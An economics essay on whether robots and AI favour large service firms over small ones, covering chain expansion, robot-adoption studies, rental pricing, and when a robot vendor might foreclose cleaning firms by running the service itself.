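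Headquarters must also be able to handle all the information. With *N* similar sites, of which it can process *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

For 100 sites and the same α, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can track only half of them, and 1.2 if it can track them all. An AI system that can read the logs from 100 buildings every night would therefore make central ownership much easier to justify.

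A robot's map can record the floor that needs a second pass, so this reason for staying small weakens. The size of λ is less certain and probably differs between trades. In taxi and delivery work, joint direction is valuable because a vehicle that is free in one district can serve the next. Cleaning a clinic across town doesn't help a company clean an office lobby better, although the two sites can share technicians and spare machines. The model's case for large firms is therefore stronger in transport than in cleaning.

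In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. A franchise's headquarters knows much more than its local operators about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work is already described in the franchise manual. AI could give an independent owner those headquarters skills if several AI models compete and are widely available. A small cleaning firm, for example, might use AI to price bids and plan shifts as well as a national company does.

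Whether robots would help service firms grow depends largely on who keeps the robots' logs. If the vendor keeps them, it could use them to bid against the cleaning firms it supplies. If a cleaning firm keeps them and can load them into another maker's machine, it can use them to help train new staff and open a second branch.

### Capital and ambition

Cleaning has been an easy trade to enter because it needs little more than mops and vacuum cleaners. Robots raise the cost of entry, but renting them removes most of that obstacle. Expensive equipment also doesn't rule out tiny firms, since some trucking companies operate with a single truck.

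Some owners don't want a bigger business. Heavy Duty Trucking says many people with one or two trucks "still think like drivers", and the Census Bureau notes that a business without employees may not be its owner's main source of income. A robot's records won't change what these owners want. But an owner who avoids growth because it means managing people might use robots to take on three more buildings. Owners who still prefer to stay small would then face competitors with lower costs.

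### How service chains spread

A more serious threat to small firms comes from investments that a company makes once and can use at every site. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, argue that such investments have already transformed American services. Restaurants and clinics have to be near their customers, so they can't serve the whole country from one place as a factory can. Information technology and new management methods made it cheaper to run the same operation in many places. In their model, adopting these methods and technologies raises a company's fixed costs but lowers its costs at each site, so the most productive firms adopt them first and expand into towns that weren't worth entering before.

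The Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, develops its recipes in a central kitchen in California and teaches them to its kitchen managers. Between 2003 and 2018 it grew from 61 to 214 restaurants and its headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450, while the average number of employees per restaurant fell. Developing the software that controls a cleaning robot is a fixed cost, like developing a recipe, because once the software works in one hotel it can run in hundreds of similar ones.

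Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg used census records of nearly every private workplace from 1977 to 2013, sorted into 445 industries. The top 10 percent of firms in each industry grew mainly by entering new places. Their share of employment rose by about 15 percentage points in the smallest cities and hardly at all in the largest. Yet within each city, the employment share of an industry's largest firm typically fell, by about 35 percent in the smallest cities and 20 percent in the largest.

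National concentration can therefore rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten towns each have two cleaning firms, all the same size. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,000 in each town and 500 nationally. A chain then enters every town and takes a third of the work, drawing equally from both local firms. The local index falls to 3,333 because each town now has three equal firms, but the national index rises to 1,333 because one company has a third of the whole market. If one of the original firms in each town then closes and the other two firms split its customers equally, the local index returns to 5,000 and the national index rises to 2,750.

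In the real data, local concentration measured by employment fell in cities of all sizes. Measured by sales, it fell in the smallest cities but rose in the largest. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2018) used a different dataset and found that when a top firm opened a site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years.

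Unlike the broader studies, *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) found that local concentration among shops rose almost in parallel with national concentration between 1992 and 2012. It used census data on the products each shop sold. Counting products may explain part of the difference, because a superstore takes sales from grocers, toy shops and clothes shops, which official statistics place in separate industries. The broader studies may be the better guide to a company that sells only cleaning, since its sales fall within one industry, but the retail result is more relevant to a vendor whose robots could clean, guard and deliver.

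### What happens to the small firms

A lower index can be good for customers and still bad for small firms. In the example, the chain's arrival makes the town's market less concentrated, but each local firm loses a third of its business. Emek Basker's *Job Creation or Destruction?* (2005) measured how Walmart openings affected retail employment in American counties. Growing places attract both chains and new jobs, so Basker used Walmart's planned opening dates to isolate the chain's own effect. Employment rose by about 100 jobs in the year a store opened, but half of that gain disappeared over the next five years as other shops closed or shrank.

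However, the arrival of chains doesn't always cause unusual job losses. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg found that top firms expanded most in small cities, but the share of jobs lost at closing and shrinking firms was no larger there than in big cities. Small cities were also growing faster, which may have left more room for existing businesses. A cleaning firm in a town with little new building would have less protection from chains.

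Robot vendors also differ from restaurant chains in that they can supply their own competitors. A town might have many cleaning firms that all rent their robots from one vendor, and a study that counted only the firms serving final customers would not measure that vendor's power over the town.

### Trust, licences and irregular jobs

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay with people on site, because machines have little data on rare situations, some professions require a licensed human, the law on AI liability is unsettled, and customers may want a person in charge. A cleaning or guarding firm also holds keys and alarm codes, lets in the plumber when a pipe bursts at night, and is responsible if a robot scratches a marble floor.

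All this keeps work local, but local owners won't necessarily do it. Hospitals need licences, patients' trust and staff who can handle emergencies, and their mistakes can cause serious harm. Yet the share of American hospitals that belonged to organisations with several sites, weighted by employment, rose from 15 percent in 1977 to 62 percent in 2013. One chain, Steward, monitored intensive-care patients across all its hospitals from a control room near Boston, while local staff remained at the bedside. A robot vendor could likewise employ a local caretaker and supervise the machines from another city.

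Trust and liability may even favour larger companies, which can offer customers a familiar name and more insurance. Trucking companies rarely give jobs that involve extra service, such as sorting cargo, to drivers who own their trucks. A vendor that lacks a licence or local contacts can also buy a firm that has them, as Knightscope did when it bought a guard company. Such deals can be attractive without robots. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that "add-on" purchases, in which private equity investors add another business to one they already own, rose from 43 percent of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 percent in 2020. The businesses bought included optometrists and car washes.

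Small firms are probably better protected from robot vendors in irregular jobs than in routine ones. A vendor recovers the cost of its software by repeating similar work at many sites, which is far easier with nightly floor cleaning than with clearing flooded basements. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as AI learns to cope with unfamiliar situations. Small firms that rely on routine contracts to cover their fixed costs could run into trouble before then. A firm that loses its nightly office work may have to charge much more to clear flooded basements, or stop taking those jobs.

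## Do robots help large firms more than small ones?

Robots could favour large service firms even if vendors never clean a building themselves and supply everyone on the same terms. Part of the cost of using robots hardly depends on how much work they do, because someone has to choose the machines, map the buildings, train the cleaners and deal with faults. Suppose this costs a cleaning firm $10,000 a month however many buildings it serves, and that a robot scrubber saves $391 a month in each building after its rent of $809, as in the earlier example. A firm with 40 buildings saves $15,640 a month, which is $5,640 more than the fixed cost, while a firm with 15 saves only $5,865 and is better off without robots. The larger firm can then cut its prices, win contracts from the smaller one and spread the $10,000 over more buildings.

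In French manufacturing, large firms were certainly the first to buy. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, used a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs data and tax files to find out which manufacturers bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 firms out of 55,390 did, but they accounted for about a fifth of manufacturing employment. The study's online appendix sorts the buyers by size:

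| Workers in 2010 | Firms | Firms that bought robots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 12 | 57.1% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 169 | 15.2% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 380 | 1.9% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 37 | 0.1% |

### Robots and the top 1 percent of firms

If large firms adopt robots first and then grow, industries with more robots should become more concentrated. Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, looked for this in 12 American manufacturing industries between 2007 and 2018. They took sales and staff numbers from the accounts of listed companies, and robot numbers from the IFR. For each industry and year, they calculated robots per thousand workers and the share of sales going to the top 1 percent of companies, which averaged about 31 percent.

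The top companies' share of sales was about 5 percentage points higher where robot density was one standard deviation higher, which here means roughly ten times as many robots per worker. Doubling the number of robots per worker goes with a rise of only about 1.5 points.

Something else, such as a new production method that suits big companies, might lead an industry both to buy robots and to become more concentrated. To reduce this problem, Firooz and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that should predict robot use without otherwise affecting concentration. Their instrument was robot density a year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries adopted robots sooner, partly because their populations were ageing faster. With the instrument, the estimate rises to about 9 points per standard deviation, or 2.6 points for each doubling.

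One study found no clear link between robots and the top companies' share of employment. It attributes this to robots replacing workers, which lets a company sell much more without hiring in proportion.

The evidence for a causal effect is weak. European robot use was a poor predictor of American robot use, with an F-statistic of about 2 (economists usually want at least 10). The link with sales holds in a test designed for weak instruments, but that test can't rule out a worldwide change that affected both European robot use and American concentration. Firooz and colleagues themselves say their results are not direct evidence of cause and effect. The contrast between sales and employment is also less certain than it looks, because both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal. The sample leaves out car making, one of the heaviest users of robots, because it had too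 few listed companies.

### What happens as robots get cheaper

Firooz and colleagues also built a model to estimate how much robots could have contributed to concentration. Each firm can produce with workers alone or pay a fixed cost every quarter to use robots as well. It uses robots if the extra profit exceeds the fixed cost, which is more likely if the firm is large and productive. They set up the model to match American manufacturing, where the 8.7 percent of firms that use robots employ 45.1 percent of workers.

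Firooz and colleagues cut the price of robots in their model by 40 percent, about as much as it fell between 2002 and 2016. This raised the top 1 percent of firms' share of sales from 26.2 to 27.7 percent. In the data, the share of the four largest firms in a typical manufacturing industry rose by nearly 3 points between 1997 and 2012, so cheaper robots could explain about half of the increase. That fraction depends heavily on how the model treats prices. In a version where firms can't change their markups, robots explain about 95 percent of the increase, which Firooz and colleagues consider implausible.

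Their most relevant result for small firms is that the effect can reverse as robots get cheaper. When robots are expensive, a lower price mainly helps the large firms that already use them. Once robots are cheap enough, medium-sized firms start using them too and win back business from the large firms.

The cleaning example shows how this could happen. In a hypothetical city with 200 cleaning contracts, one large firm has 40, eight medium firms have 15 each and ten small firms have four each. A robot saves $1,200 of labour per building, and the fixed cost is still $10,000 a month. The number of buildings a firm needs to cover that cost follows from these figures, but the market shares are invented to show the direction of change.

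| Monthly rent | Saving per building | Buildings needed to cover the fixed cost | Who uses robots | Large firm's share | Medium firms' share | Small firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $0 | – | Nobody | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| $809 | $391 | 26 | Large firm | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| $600 | $600 | 17 | Large firm | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| $300 | $900 | 12 | Large and medium firms | 23% | 63% | 14% |

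As the rent falls to $600, only the large firm can use robots, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 890 to about 1,270. At $300 the medium firms adopt them as well, and the index falls to about 1,045. Once a medium firm has paid the fixed cost, it saves as much as the large firm does by using a robot on another building, so it can match the large firm's bids.

The small firms lose business at every step, even when concentration is falling. Even with free robots, a firm with four buildings would save only $4,800 a month, less than half the fixed cost, so cheaper robots can't help it unless the fixed cost falls too.

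Firooz and colleagues find that American manufacturing was still at the stage where cheaper robots increase concentration. They assume a fixed number of firms, so none can enter or close. They also take the price of robots as given, although Leone found that it depends on competition among the sellers in each country.

### A subsidy that favours large firms

In the same model, a subsidy for robots makes people better off overall. Firms with market power produce too little, and cheaper robots lead them to produce more. But the subsidy also shifts sales towards large firms with high markups, so beyond a certain point it does more harm than good. If only the long run counts, the best rate is about 1.42 percent of a robot's value, and the gain is worth 4.23 percent of consumption. But people consume less for some years while the extra robots are built. When Firooz and colleagues include those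 years, the best rate falls to 0.64 percent and the gain to 0.43 percent.

In the model, the government pays these rates every quarter on every robot in use, so the subsidies are larger than they look. Using a robot for a quarter costs about 3 percent of its value (1 percent in interest and 2 percent in wear), so a subsidy of 1.42 percent cuts the cost almost in half, and the lower rate cuts it by about a fifth. Either subsidy would raise the top firms' share of sales, so the result doesn't support subsidising robots to protect small businesses. A subsidy aimed at the fixed cost might work differently, but the model doesn't include one.

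### What happens to competitors

Acemoglu and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2015, value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew by about 20 percent more at French firms that bought robots than at similar firms that didn't, and hours worked grew by about 11 percent more. When they gave large firms more weight, the figures fell to about 9 and 5 percent. This suggests that smaller adopters gained more in percentage terms, and that large firms' main advantage was that they were more likely to buy robots.

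To measure the effect on competitors, they calculated how much each firm's markets overlapped with those of robot users. Two furniture makers might differ, for example, because one also sells metal shelving and faces more rivals with robots. If the share of a firm's markets held by competitors with robots was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by about 2.5 percent and its value added by about 2.1 percent, though the value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Across a whole industry, the average level of adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment, because competitors' losses (3.9 percent) outweighed adopters' gains (0.7 percent).

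Other countries show similar patterns. Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that output rose by roughly 15 percent at Dutch firms that adopted robots. *Robots and firms*, by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues say its results for competitors agree with their own from France.

However, some of the adopters' growth probably had nothing to do with robots. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) uses customs records to identify 859 French manufacturers that imported robots between 1994 and 2013. In the five years before their first purchase, these firms' sales and employment were already growing faster than other firms'. A growing firm has good reason to buy a robot, and it would probably have gained market share anyway. When the paper instead compares firms by how easily robots could do their workers'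 jobs, it finds that the more exposed firms cut more jobs. The French comparison may therefore exaggerate how much robots make firms grow.

### Markups in European manufacturing

A firm that cuts its costs with robots can lower its prices or keep the difference. Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, studied this in 14 manufacturing industries in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden from 2004 to 2013. They estimated each firm's markup from the share of its sales revenue spent on materials. They then compared five-year changes in industries that added many robots with those in industries that added few.

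A doubling of the robots in an industry was associated with a rise in markups of about 3 percent at the tenth of firms that already had the highest markups, and a fall of about 1.5 to 2 percent at most other firms. Sales fell by about 5 percent at the smallest tenth of firms and rose by 3 to 3.5 percent at fairly large ones. The estimate for the largest tenth is also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So robots may have helped a broader group of large firms than the word "superstar" suggests.

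The fall in ordinary firms' markups is better established than the rise in top firms' markups. The rise disappears when Südekum and colleagues estimate markups with a more flexible method, and it becomes statistically unclear when they use robot purchases in other countries as an instrument. They also had robot numbers only for whole industries, so they couldn't tell which firms had bought robots.

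The French and European studies probably both understate the harm to small firms, because they leave out firms that lost so much business that they closed. The French sample contains only firms active from 2010 to 2015, and the European sample contains only firms present at both the start and end of a five-year period.

Südekum and colleagues found no similar advantage for leading firms from computers and software. They suggest that the fixed costs of these technologies have fallen so far that most firms already use them. If so, the leading firms' advantage from robots might also disappear once robots are cheap and easy to set up. But Südekum and colleagues add that computers may matter more in services than in factories. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's work on restaurants and clinics suggests that information technology helped the largest service firms expand.

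### Why services may be different

Almost all of this evidence comes from factories because few service firms had robots when the data were collected. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports that 1.55 percent of all German workplaces used robots in 2018, compared with 8.22 percent in manufacturing. Large firms were also more likely to use robots across the American economy. Firooz and colleagues cite census figures for 2016 to 2018 in which 5.1 percent of firms in the top 1 percent of their industry by employment used robots, compared with 1.7 percent of firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

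Newer studies of services mostly look at workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, last updated in May 2026, used regional differences in subsidies to study robots in Japanese nursing homes. Homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts. *Service Robots and Workforce Transformation* examined 3,636 restaurants and focused on part-time staff, whose jobs robots may replace or make easier. These findings do not show whether homes or restaurants with robots took customers from those without.

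Service robots could favour large firms less than industrial arms do. Most of what a factory pays for an arm goes on integration, while a robotic floor scrubber arrives nearly ready to use. Much of the remaining setup, such as mapping, must be repeated in every new building. A large cleaning firm still has to do this work for each new site, although its staff may get quicker at it. The size of the building matters more than the number of customers, because mapping a big office once can save many hours of cleaning.

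### What renting changes

Renting removes the purchase price of robots, but large firms may still benefit more than small ones. In Firooz and colleagues' model, firms rent robots at the same rate, but large firms gain the most because using robots carries a fixed cost. When the researchers removed that cost, every firm used robots and the price of robots no longer affected concentration.

Renting therefore helps small firms most if the supplier also does the work that creates the fixed cost. Suppose a vendor's technician looks after robots in 100 buildings belonging to many cleaning firms. The $10,000 fixed cost comes to $100 a building, and the vendor can charge $909 a month with everything included. A firm with a single building saves $291. Even the firm with 40 buildings should accept the offer, because employing its own technician costs $250 a building.

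Intermediaries already help spread the fixed cost of robots across factories. *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, by Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, used records of transactions between Hungarian firms to trace who supplied their robots. It found that most adopters got them through integration companies, and that these adopters tended to be smaller than firms that imported robots directly. In the hotel trade, an executive quoted by China Daily (2025) proposed leasing robots and sharing technicians between companies, which would also spread the fixed cost.

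Monthly rental pricing can also favour large firms. A scrubber that rents for $809 a month has to save about 40 hours of work a month at $20 an hour to cover its rent. A small office may not have that much floor to clean. A large firm might share one robot between two such offices on the same street, while a firm that cleans only one would have to pay for the robot's idle time. An hourly price would remove this disadvantage, but a minimum set-up fee like Brightpick's would bring it back, as would a 36-month contract if the cleaning firm's customers can leave sooner.

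Renting is still uncommon. IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) counted just over 24,500 robots in rental fleets in 2024, up 31 percent from 2023. Suppliers sold more than 199,000 professional service robots in 2024. Both figures are incomplete because they come from a sample of 294 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*.

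If renting with full support spreads, the advantage of size moves from the large cleaning firm to the vendor. Small firms could then compete with large ones on nearly equal terms, as long as vendors compete for their business. But a vendor that maintains scrubbers in hundreds of buildings would also be well placed to bid for the cleaning contracts itself.

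## When would a vendor run the service instead of renting out robots?

A vendor that is well placed to win cleaning contracts doesn't always gain from winning them. It can raise the rent on its robots to take much of what they save a cleaning firm, and running the service brings extra work as well as extra revenue. An invented example, with figures per hour of cleaning, shows which choice is more profitable.

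### One monopoly, one profit

A small cleaning firm pays $20 for an hour of human labour and has $5 of overhead for supervision, travel, insurance and finding customers. Many such firms compete, so the going price is $25. A robot that costs its only vendor $6 an hour to provide can now do the same work.

If the vendor rents out the robot for just under $20, cleaning firms will take it and the vendor earns about $14. If it does the cleaning itself, it can charge just under $25, but it has to hire its own supervisors and salespeople in a trade it doesn't know. Its overhead is $8, which leaves about $11, so it prefers to rent out the robot. The small firms survive but gain almost nothing from the robot, and building managers pay what they paid before.

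Let *c* be the cost of the robot, *w* the cost of the labour it replaces, *f* the cleaning firm's overhead and *v* the vendor's. The vendor earns *w* − *c* from renting out the robot and *w* + *f* − *c* − *v* from running the service. The costs of labour and the robot cancel out, so the service earns more only if *v* is smaller than *f*. If the vendor's overhead were $3, it would earn $16 from the service and would take over the cleaning because it was the more efficient operator.

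Building managers pay for cleaning only once, so there is only one monopoly profit to collect, and the vendor can collect it through the rent. This is the single-monopoly-profit argument, which Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others in the Chicago School used in the 1970s to question the idea of foreclosure. According to Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006), economists then had to work out exactly when a monopolist would want to exclude the firms that buy from it. Most of their answers start with a vendor that can't collect all of that profit through the rent.

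### When the rent is too low

Suppose a law or a long contract holds the rent to $12 an hour. The vendor then earns $6 by renting. Cleaning firms with rented robots have costs of $17, and competition brings the price down to that level. But if the vendor refuses to rent, the firms have to go back to human labour, the price returns to $25, and the vendor earns $11 by cleaning. The vendor makes $5 an hour more by refusing, although it is the less efficient cleaner. Building managers pay $8 an hour more than they would if the firms had robots.

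With these costs, the vendor makes more money by refusing to rent out robots whenever the rent cap is below $17. A cap meant to help small firms could therefore leave them with no robots, unless the vendor were also required to rent to them.

If there is no cap but a rival's robot costs $9 an hour to provide, the original vendor can't charge more than about $9, so renting earns it $3. Refusing to rent would achieve nothing, because cleaning firms would use the rival's robot and charge $14, which is what the vendor's own service costs to run.

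| Situation | Highest rent | Profit from renting | Profit from running the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, overhead $8 | $20 | $14 | $11 |
| One vendor, overhead $3 | $20 | $14 | $16 |
| One vendor, overhead $8, rent capped | $12 | $6 | $11, if it refuses to rent |
| A rival's robot costs $9, overhead $8 | $9 | $3 | $0 |
| Several vendors' robots cost $6, overhead $8 | $6 | $0 | Loss of $3 |

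Competition between vendors thus removes both the high rent and the reason to exclude anyone. CPB's *Vertical foreclosure policy framework*, a guide for policymakers, similarly concludes that foreclosure is unlikely to do harm where competition is fierce among both suppliers and their customers. But small firms may still not survive. If several vendors had robots that cost $6 and overhead of $3, they could clean for $9 while independent firms charged $11, so building managers would pay less and the small firms would disappear.

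Two vendors may not be enough to keep the rent down. Suppose both can supply robots for $6, and one stops renting them out and sells cleaning itself. Independent firms can then get robots only from the other vendor, which can raise the rent to almost $9 before the first vendor's cleaning service, at $14, becomes cheaper than theirs. The price of cleaning rises from $11 to almost $14. This idea is known as raising rivals' costs, and Fumagalli and Motta (2019) trace it in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* to a 1990 paper by Ordover and colleagues. But the vendor still renting out robots gets much of the benefit. The one that withdrew gains only if some customers stay with its service at the higher price, and it must resist going back to renting now that rents are higher.

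### A vendor that can't keep its prices high

Hart and Tirole (1990) explained in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* why even a sole vendor with no cap on its rent may be unable to collect the full $14.

Suppose a city buys 14,000 hours of cleaning a month at $25 an hour, and 1,000 more for every dollar the price falls. The vendor leases two firms, A and B, enough robots for 7,000 hours each, for a fixed monthly fee that works out at $20 an hour. Once B has signed, the vendor can offer A a private deal for another 3,500 hours. The extra cleaning pushes the price down to $21.50, but the vendor and A together still earn about $12,000 a month more. B still has to pay its fee and loses $24,500 a month. B can foresee this, so it won't agree to $20.

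The problem gets worse as the number of cleaning firms grows. If the vendor deals secretly with *n* identical firms, the price settles at 11 + 28 ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars, where $11 is the cost of the robot plus a small firm's overhead:

| Cleaning firms | Price per hour | Vendor's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $196,000 |
| 2 | $20.33 | $174,000 |
| 5 | $15.67 | $109,000 |
| 20 | $12.33 | $36,000 |

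If the vendor refuses to rent and cleans the whole city itself, it earns $11 on each of 14,000 hours, or $154,000. That is more than it can get by renting to three or more firms, even though its overhead is $3 higher than theirs. A monopolist therefore has the strongest reason to exclude its customers in trades with many small, competing firms, such as cleaning. The vendor would earn even more by buying one of the firms, whose overhead is only $5, and supplying nobody else.

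These figures depend on some strong assumptions. The vendor makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and keeps all the profit, firms commit to a number of robots before they set their prices, and a firm that gets a surprising offer doesn't suspect that its competitors got one too. The most important assumption is that the offers are secret. If every firm could see what the others paid, the vendor could hold the price at $25 without excluding anyone. Rey and Tirole point out that a law requiring equal terms for all renters, though meant to weaken the monopoly, could protect it in the same way.

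The vendor might instead sign an exclusive contract with one firm. Hart and Tirole think this is often a poor substitute for owning the firm, because the firm can't easily check whether the vendor is supplying others, and courts may not enforce the contract. Ownership also leaves the vendor free to rent to other firms. If cleaning firms can get a worse robot elsewhere, an integrated vendor will usually keep renting to them, at a price just low enough to stop them switching. Foreclosure may therefore look like an ordinary rental on unfavourable terms.

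Laboratory tests give the theory partial support. Rey and Tirole describe an experiment in which one player acted as a monopoly supplier to two buyers. Output was close to the monopoly level when offers were public or when the supplier owned one of the buyers. When offers were secret, output was often higher and profits lower, as the theory predicts. Evidence from real industries is thin and mixed. American cable operators that owned television channels tended to exclude competing channels. But when US Steel took control of a huge area of iron ore in 1905–06, its biggest customers, the railways, seem to have benefited, although one economist has disputed this.

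### Refusing today to avoid a competitor tomorrow

Fumagalli and Motta show that a vendor may exclude cleaning firms even when it could collect a high rent from them. Suppose a cleaning firm needs two years of work to recover the cost of learning to run a fleet of robots. The vendor is the only robot maker this year, but a newcomer with a cheaper robot may arrive next year. If independent firms have learned to use robots by then, they can switch to the newcomer, and the original vendor may earn nothing. If the vendor instead refuses to rent this year and does the cleaning itself, no independent firm learns, and the newcomer finds nobody else able to use its robots.

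In the example, refusing costs the vendor at most $3 an hour this year, the difference between $14 and $11, but may let it keep earning $11 next year. The newcomer may decide not to enter. If it does enter, it has to sell through the original vendor, which can demand a share of the savings from the better robot. Fumagalli and Motta find that the incentive to exclude is stronger when the newcomer can't be kept out, because a monopoly over cleaning is then worth more.

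The strategy works less well against a newcomer that runs its own cleaning service, because such a newcomer doesn't need independent firms. Start-ups such as Tau Robotics, which sell cleaning directly to households, would be hard to keep out this way. The strategy also fails if learning to use robots is easy, because independent firms can start up as soon as the newcomer arrives.

### Slower repairs and older software

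A vendor that rents out cleaning robots and also runs its own cleaning service can favour that service without refusing to rent to anyone. It might repair its renters' robots last or give them software updates six months late.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this behaviour in the AI industry, where some companies sell other developers access to an AI model and also offer competing applications of their own. (Inference means running a trained model.) The supplier chooses how fast and reliable the model is for its own application and for its rivals'. Worse service sends some of the rivals' customers to the supplier's application, but it also drives some rivals away, and they stop paying for access. At the supplier's most profitable choice, the gap in quality is

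Δ*q* = (1 ÷ γ) × { α*mS*[(1 − *S*) + *s*] − *p*ρη ÷ *q* }.

The part before the minus sign is the gain from winning customers, where α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the supplier, *m* is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, *S* is its market share and *s* is the share of each rival. The part after the minus sign is the lost revenue from access, where *p* is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival is active, η measures how strongly that probability responds to quality, and *q* is the quality rivals receive. A higher γ means that quality is more expensive to provide.

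The gap therefore grows when rivals depend heavily on the supplier and the supplier's own application is highly profitable. It shrinks when access is expensive or rivals can leave easily. Robot rental involves the same trade-off. At a rent of $20, the vendor loses $14 for every hour a neglected renter gives up, but at $12 it loses only $6, so it can better afford to neglect repairs.

Besanson assumes a single supplier, identical rivals and the standard logit formula for how customers choose between applications. The single-supplier assumption matters most, and Besanson accepts that the incentive weakens when software lets developers switch easily between AI models. The direction of the results is more believable than the numbers. The paper reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, but the formula can't give more than about 0.08 with the values listed for the company, even if Google lost no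 revenue from access.

Besanson extends the analysis to a pattern called "open early, closed late", in which the supplier treats everyone equally while rivals are deciding whether to build on its model. Once switching has become expensive, it lowers the quality they get until they are almost ready to leave. If changing robots would cost a cleaning firm the equivalent of $2 an hour, the vendor can make its service up to $2 an hour worse without losing the firm. A vendor could also reserve its newest robots for its own crews. In Besanson's model, the gain from holding back a better product grows with how much better it is than the ordinary one and with the share of customers who can't get it. Safety can be a legitimate reason to hold a new product back, so restricted access alone doesn't prove foreclosure.

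### What integration adds and what it costs

Integration can also lower prices. Suppose only one cleaning firm in the city could use the robots and human cleaners were unavailable. The vendor would charge $20 an hour in rent. The firm would add its own markup and charge $32, and the city would buy only 7,000 hours. A single company that supplied the robots and did the cleaning would charge $25, sell twice as many hours and earn a third more than the two separate companies together. Economists call the problem of two successive markups double marginalisation. It matters less for ordinary cleaning because human cleaners keep the price at $25 or below. A flat monthly rent also largely avoids it, since an extra hour of use adds nothing to the firm's rent.

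Faster learning is probably a bigger benefit. Compound argues that a company running its own robots can often launch sooner, because people can help the machines behind the scenes and step back gradually. It can also choose easy sites. Tau started with selected applicants in San Francisco, according to ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Responsibility is clearer too, since the customer has only one company to call if the cleaning is poor. A vendor that owns the cleaning business also doesn't have to worry about a robot maker raising the rent, which may make an independent cleaning firm hesitate to redesign its work around one maker's robot.

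The vendor also takes on costs that renters used to bear. The $6-an-hour robot in the example might cost $1,800 a month and work 300 hours. If the vendor can sell only 200 of those hours, the robot costs $9 an hour, and the vendor's profit from cleaning falls from $11 to $8 an hour. Under a flat monthly rent, the cleaning firm would have paid for the idle hours. Growth also takes more capital, because the vendor has to pay for local staff and unsold hours as well as robots. Hart and Tirole note that local managers may do less to find savings than owners would, because the company keeps the benefit of their ideas.

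A vendor that starts cleaning may also worry the firms that rent its robots. Suppose a vendor with overhead of $3 rents out robots in ten cities of equal size. Taking over the cleaning in one city earns it $2 an hour more there. If renters in the other nine cities then cut their rental hours by just 2 percent, the vendor loses more than it gains. AT&T faced this problem in the 1990s, when it was about to compete with the regional phone companies that bought its telephone equipment. In 1995 it decided to split off the equipment business. Rey and Tirole show that such a split can be profitable when a company would lose more from worried customers buying less than it would gain by favouring its own service.

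Some vendors will prefer to make service firms feel secure. In August 2026 the delivery-robot company Robot.com announced a seven-year agreement with Sodexo, a large catering and facilities company, to expand robot delivery on North American campuses (*Robot.com and Sodexo Sign Seven-Year Agreement to Expand Partnership* (2026)). Independent firms may also find uses that a robot's maker hadn't thought of. CERRE's *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026) gives this as one reason platform owners sometimes open their systems voluntarily.

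### The case founders and investors make

Many technology investors think selling the finished service is the better business. *The Rise of Full Stack Startups* (Dixon, Srinivasan and Evans, 2014), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contrasts the old approach of selling new technology to an industry with building a complete service that bypasses the industry's existing companies.

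Dixon (2015), in *The Full-Stack Startup*, uses taxis as the main example. Several start-ups had tried to sell software to taxi companies, but the companies didn't see it as a competitive advantage and often had nobody who could evaluate it. Uber and Lyft instead built the whole service around their own software. Dixon adds that a company without a relationship with the final customer struggles to get paid for the value it creates or to collect the data it needs. The drawback is that founders have to be good at many things besides software, including marketing, supply chains and regulation.

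Dixon's argument is compatible with the single-monopoly-profit argument, which assumes that cleaning firms know what a robot is worth. If they distrust the robot and will pay only $12 to rent it, the vendor earns $6 by renting it out and $11 by cleaning with it. The vendor has the same reason to run the service as it would under a rent cap, but it isn't excluding anyone, because the cleaning firms could have rented the robots. Building managers get one more cleaning company to choose from. The vendor's reason to run the service itself should weaken as cleaning firms see robots working in other companies' buildings.

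The start-up investor Y Combinator has since applied the idea to AI. In its summer 2025 call for new companies, reproduced by Confluence VC, it suggested starting a law firm staffed with AI agents instead of selling software to lawyers: "Instead of selling to the dinosaurs, you could make them extinct." The targets in its 2026 call include insurance, accounting and healthcare administration, according to UrbanGeekz (2026). Robots are harder to finance than software, and in *Requests for Startups* Y Combinator also asks for companies that would fund such equipment.

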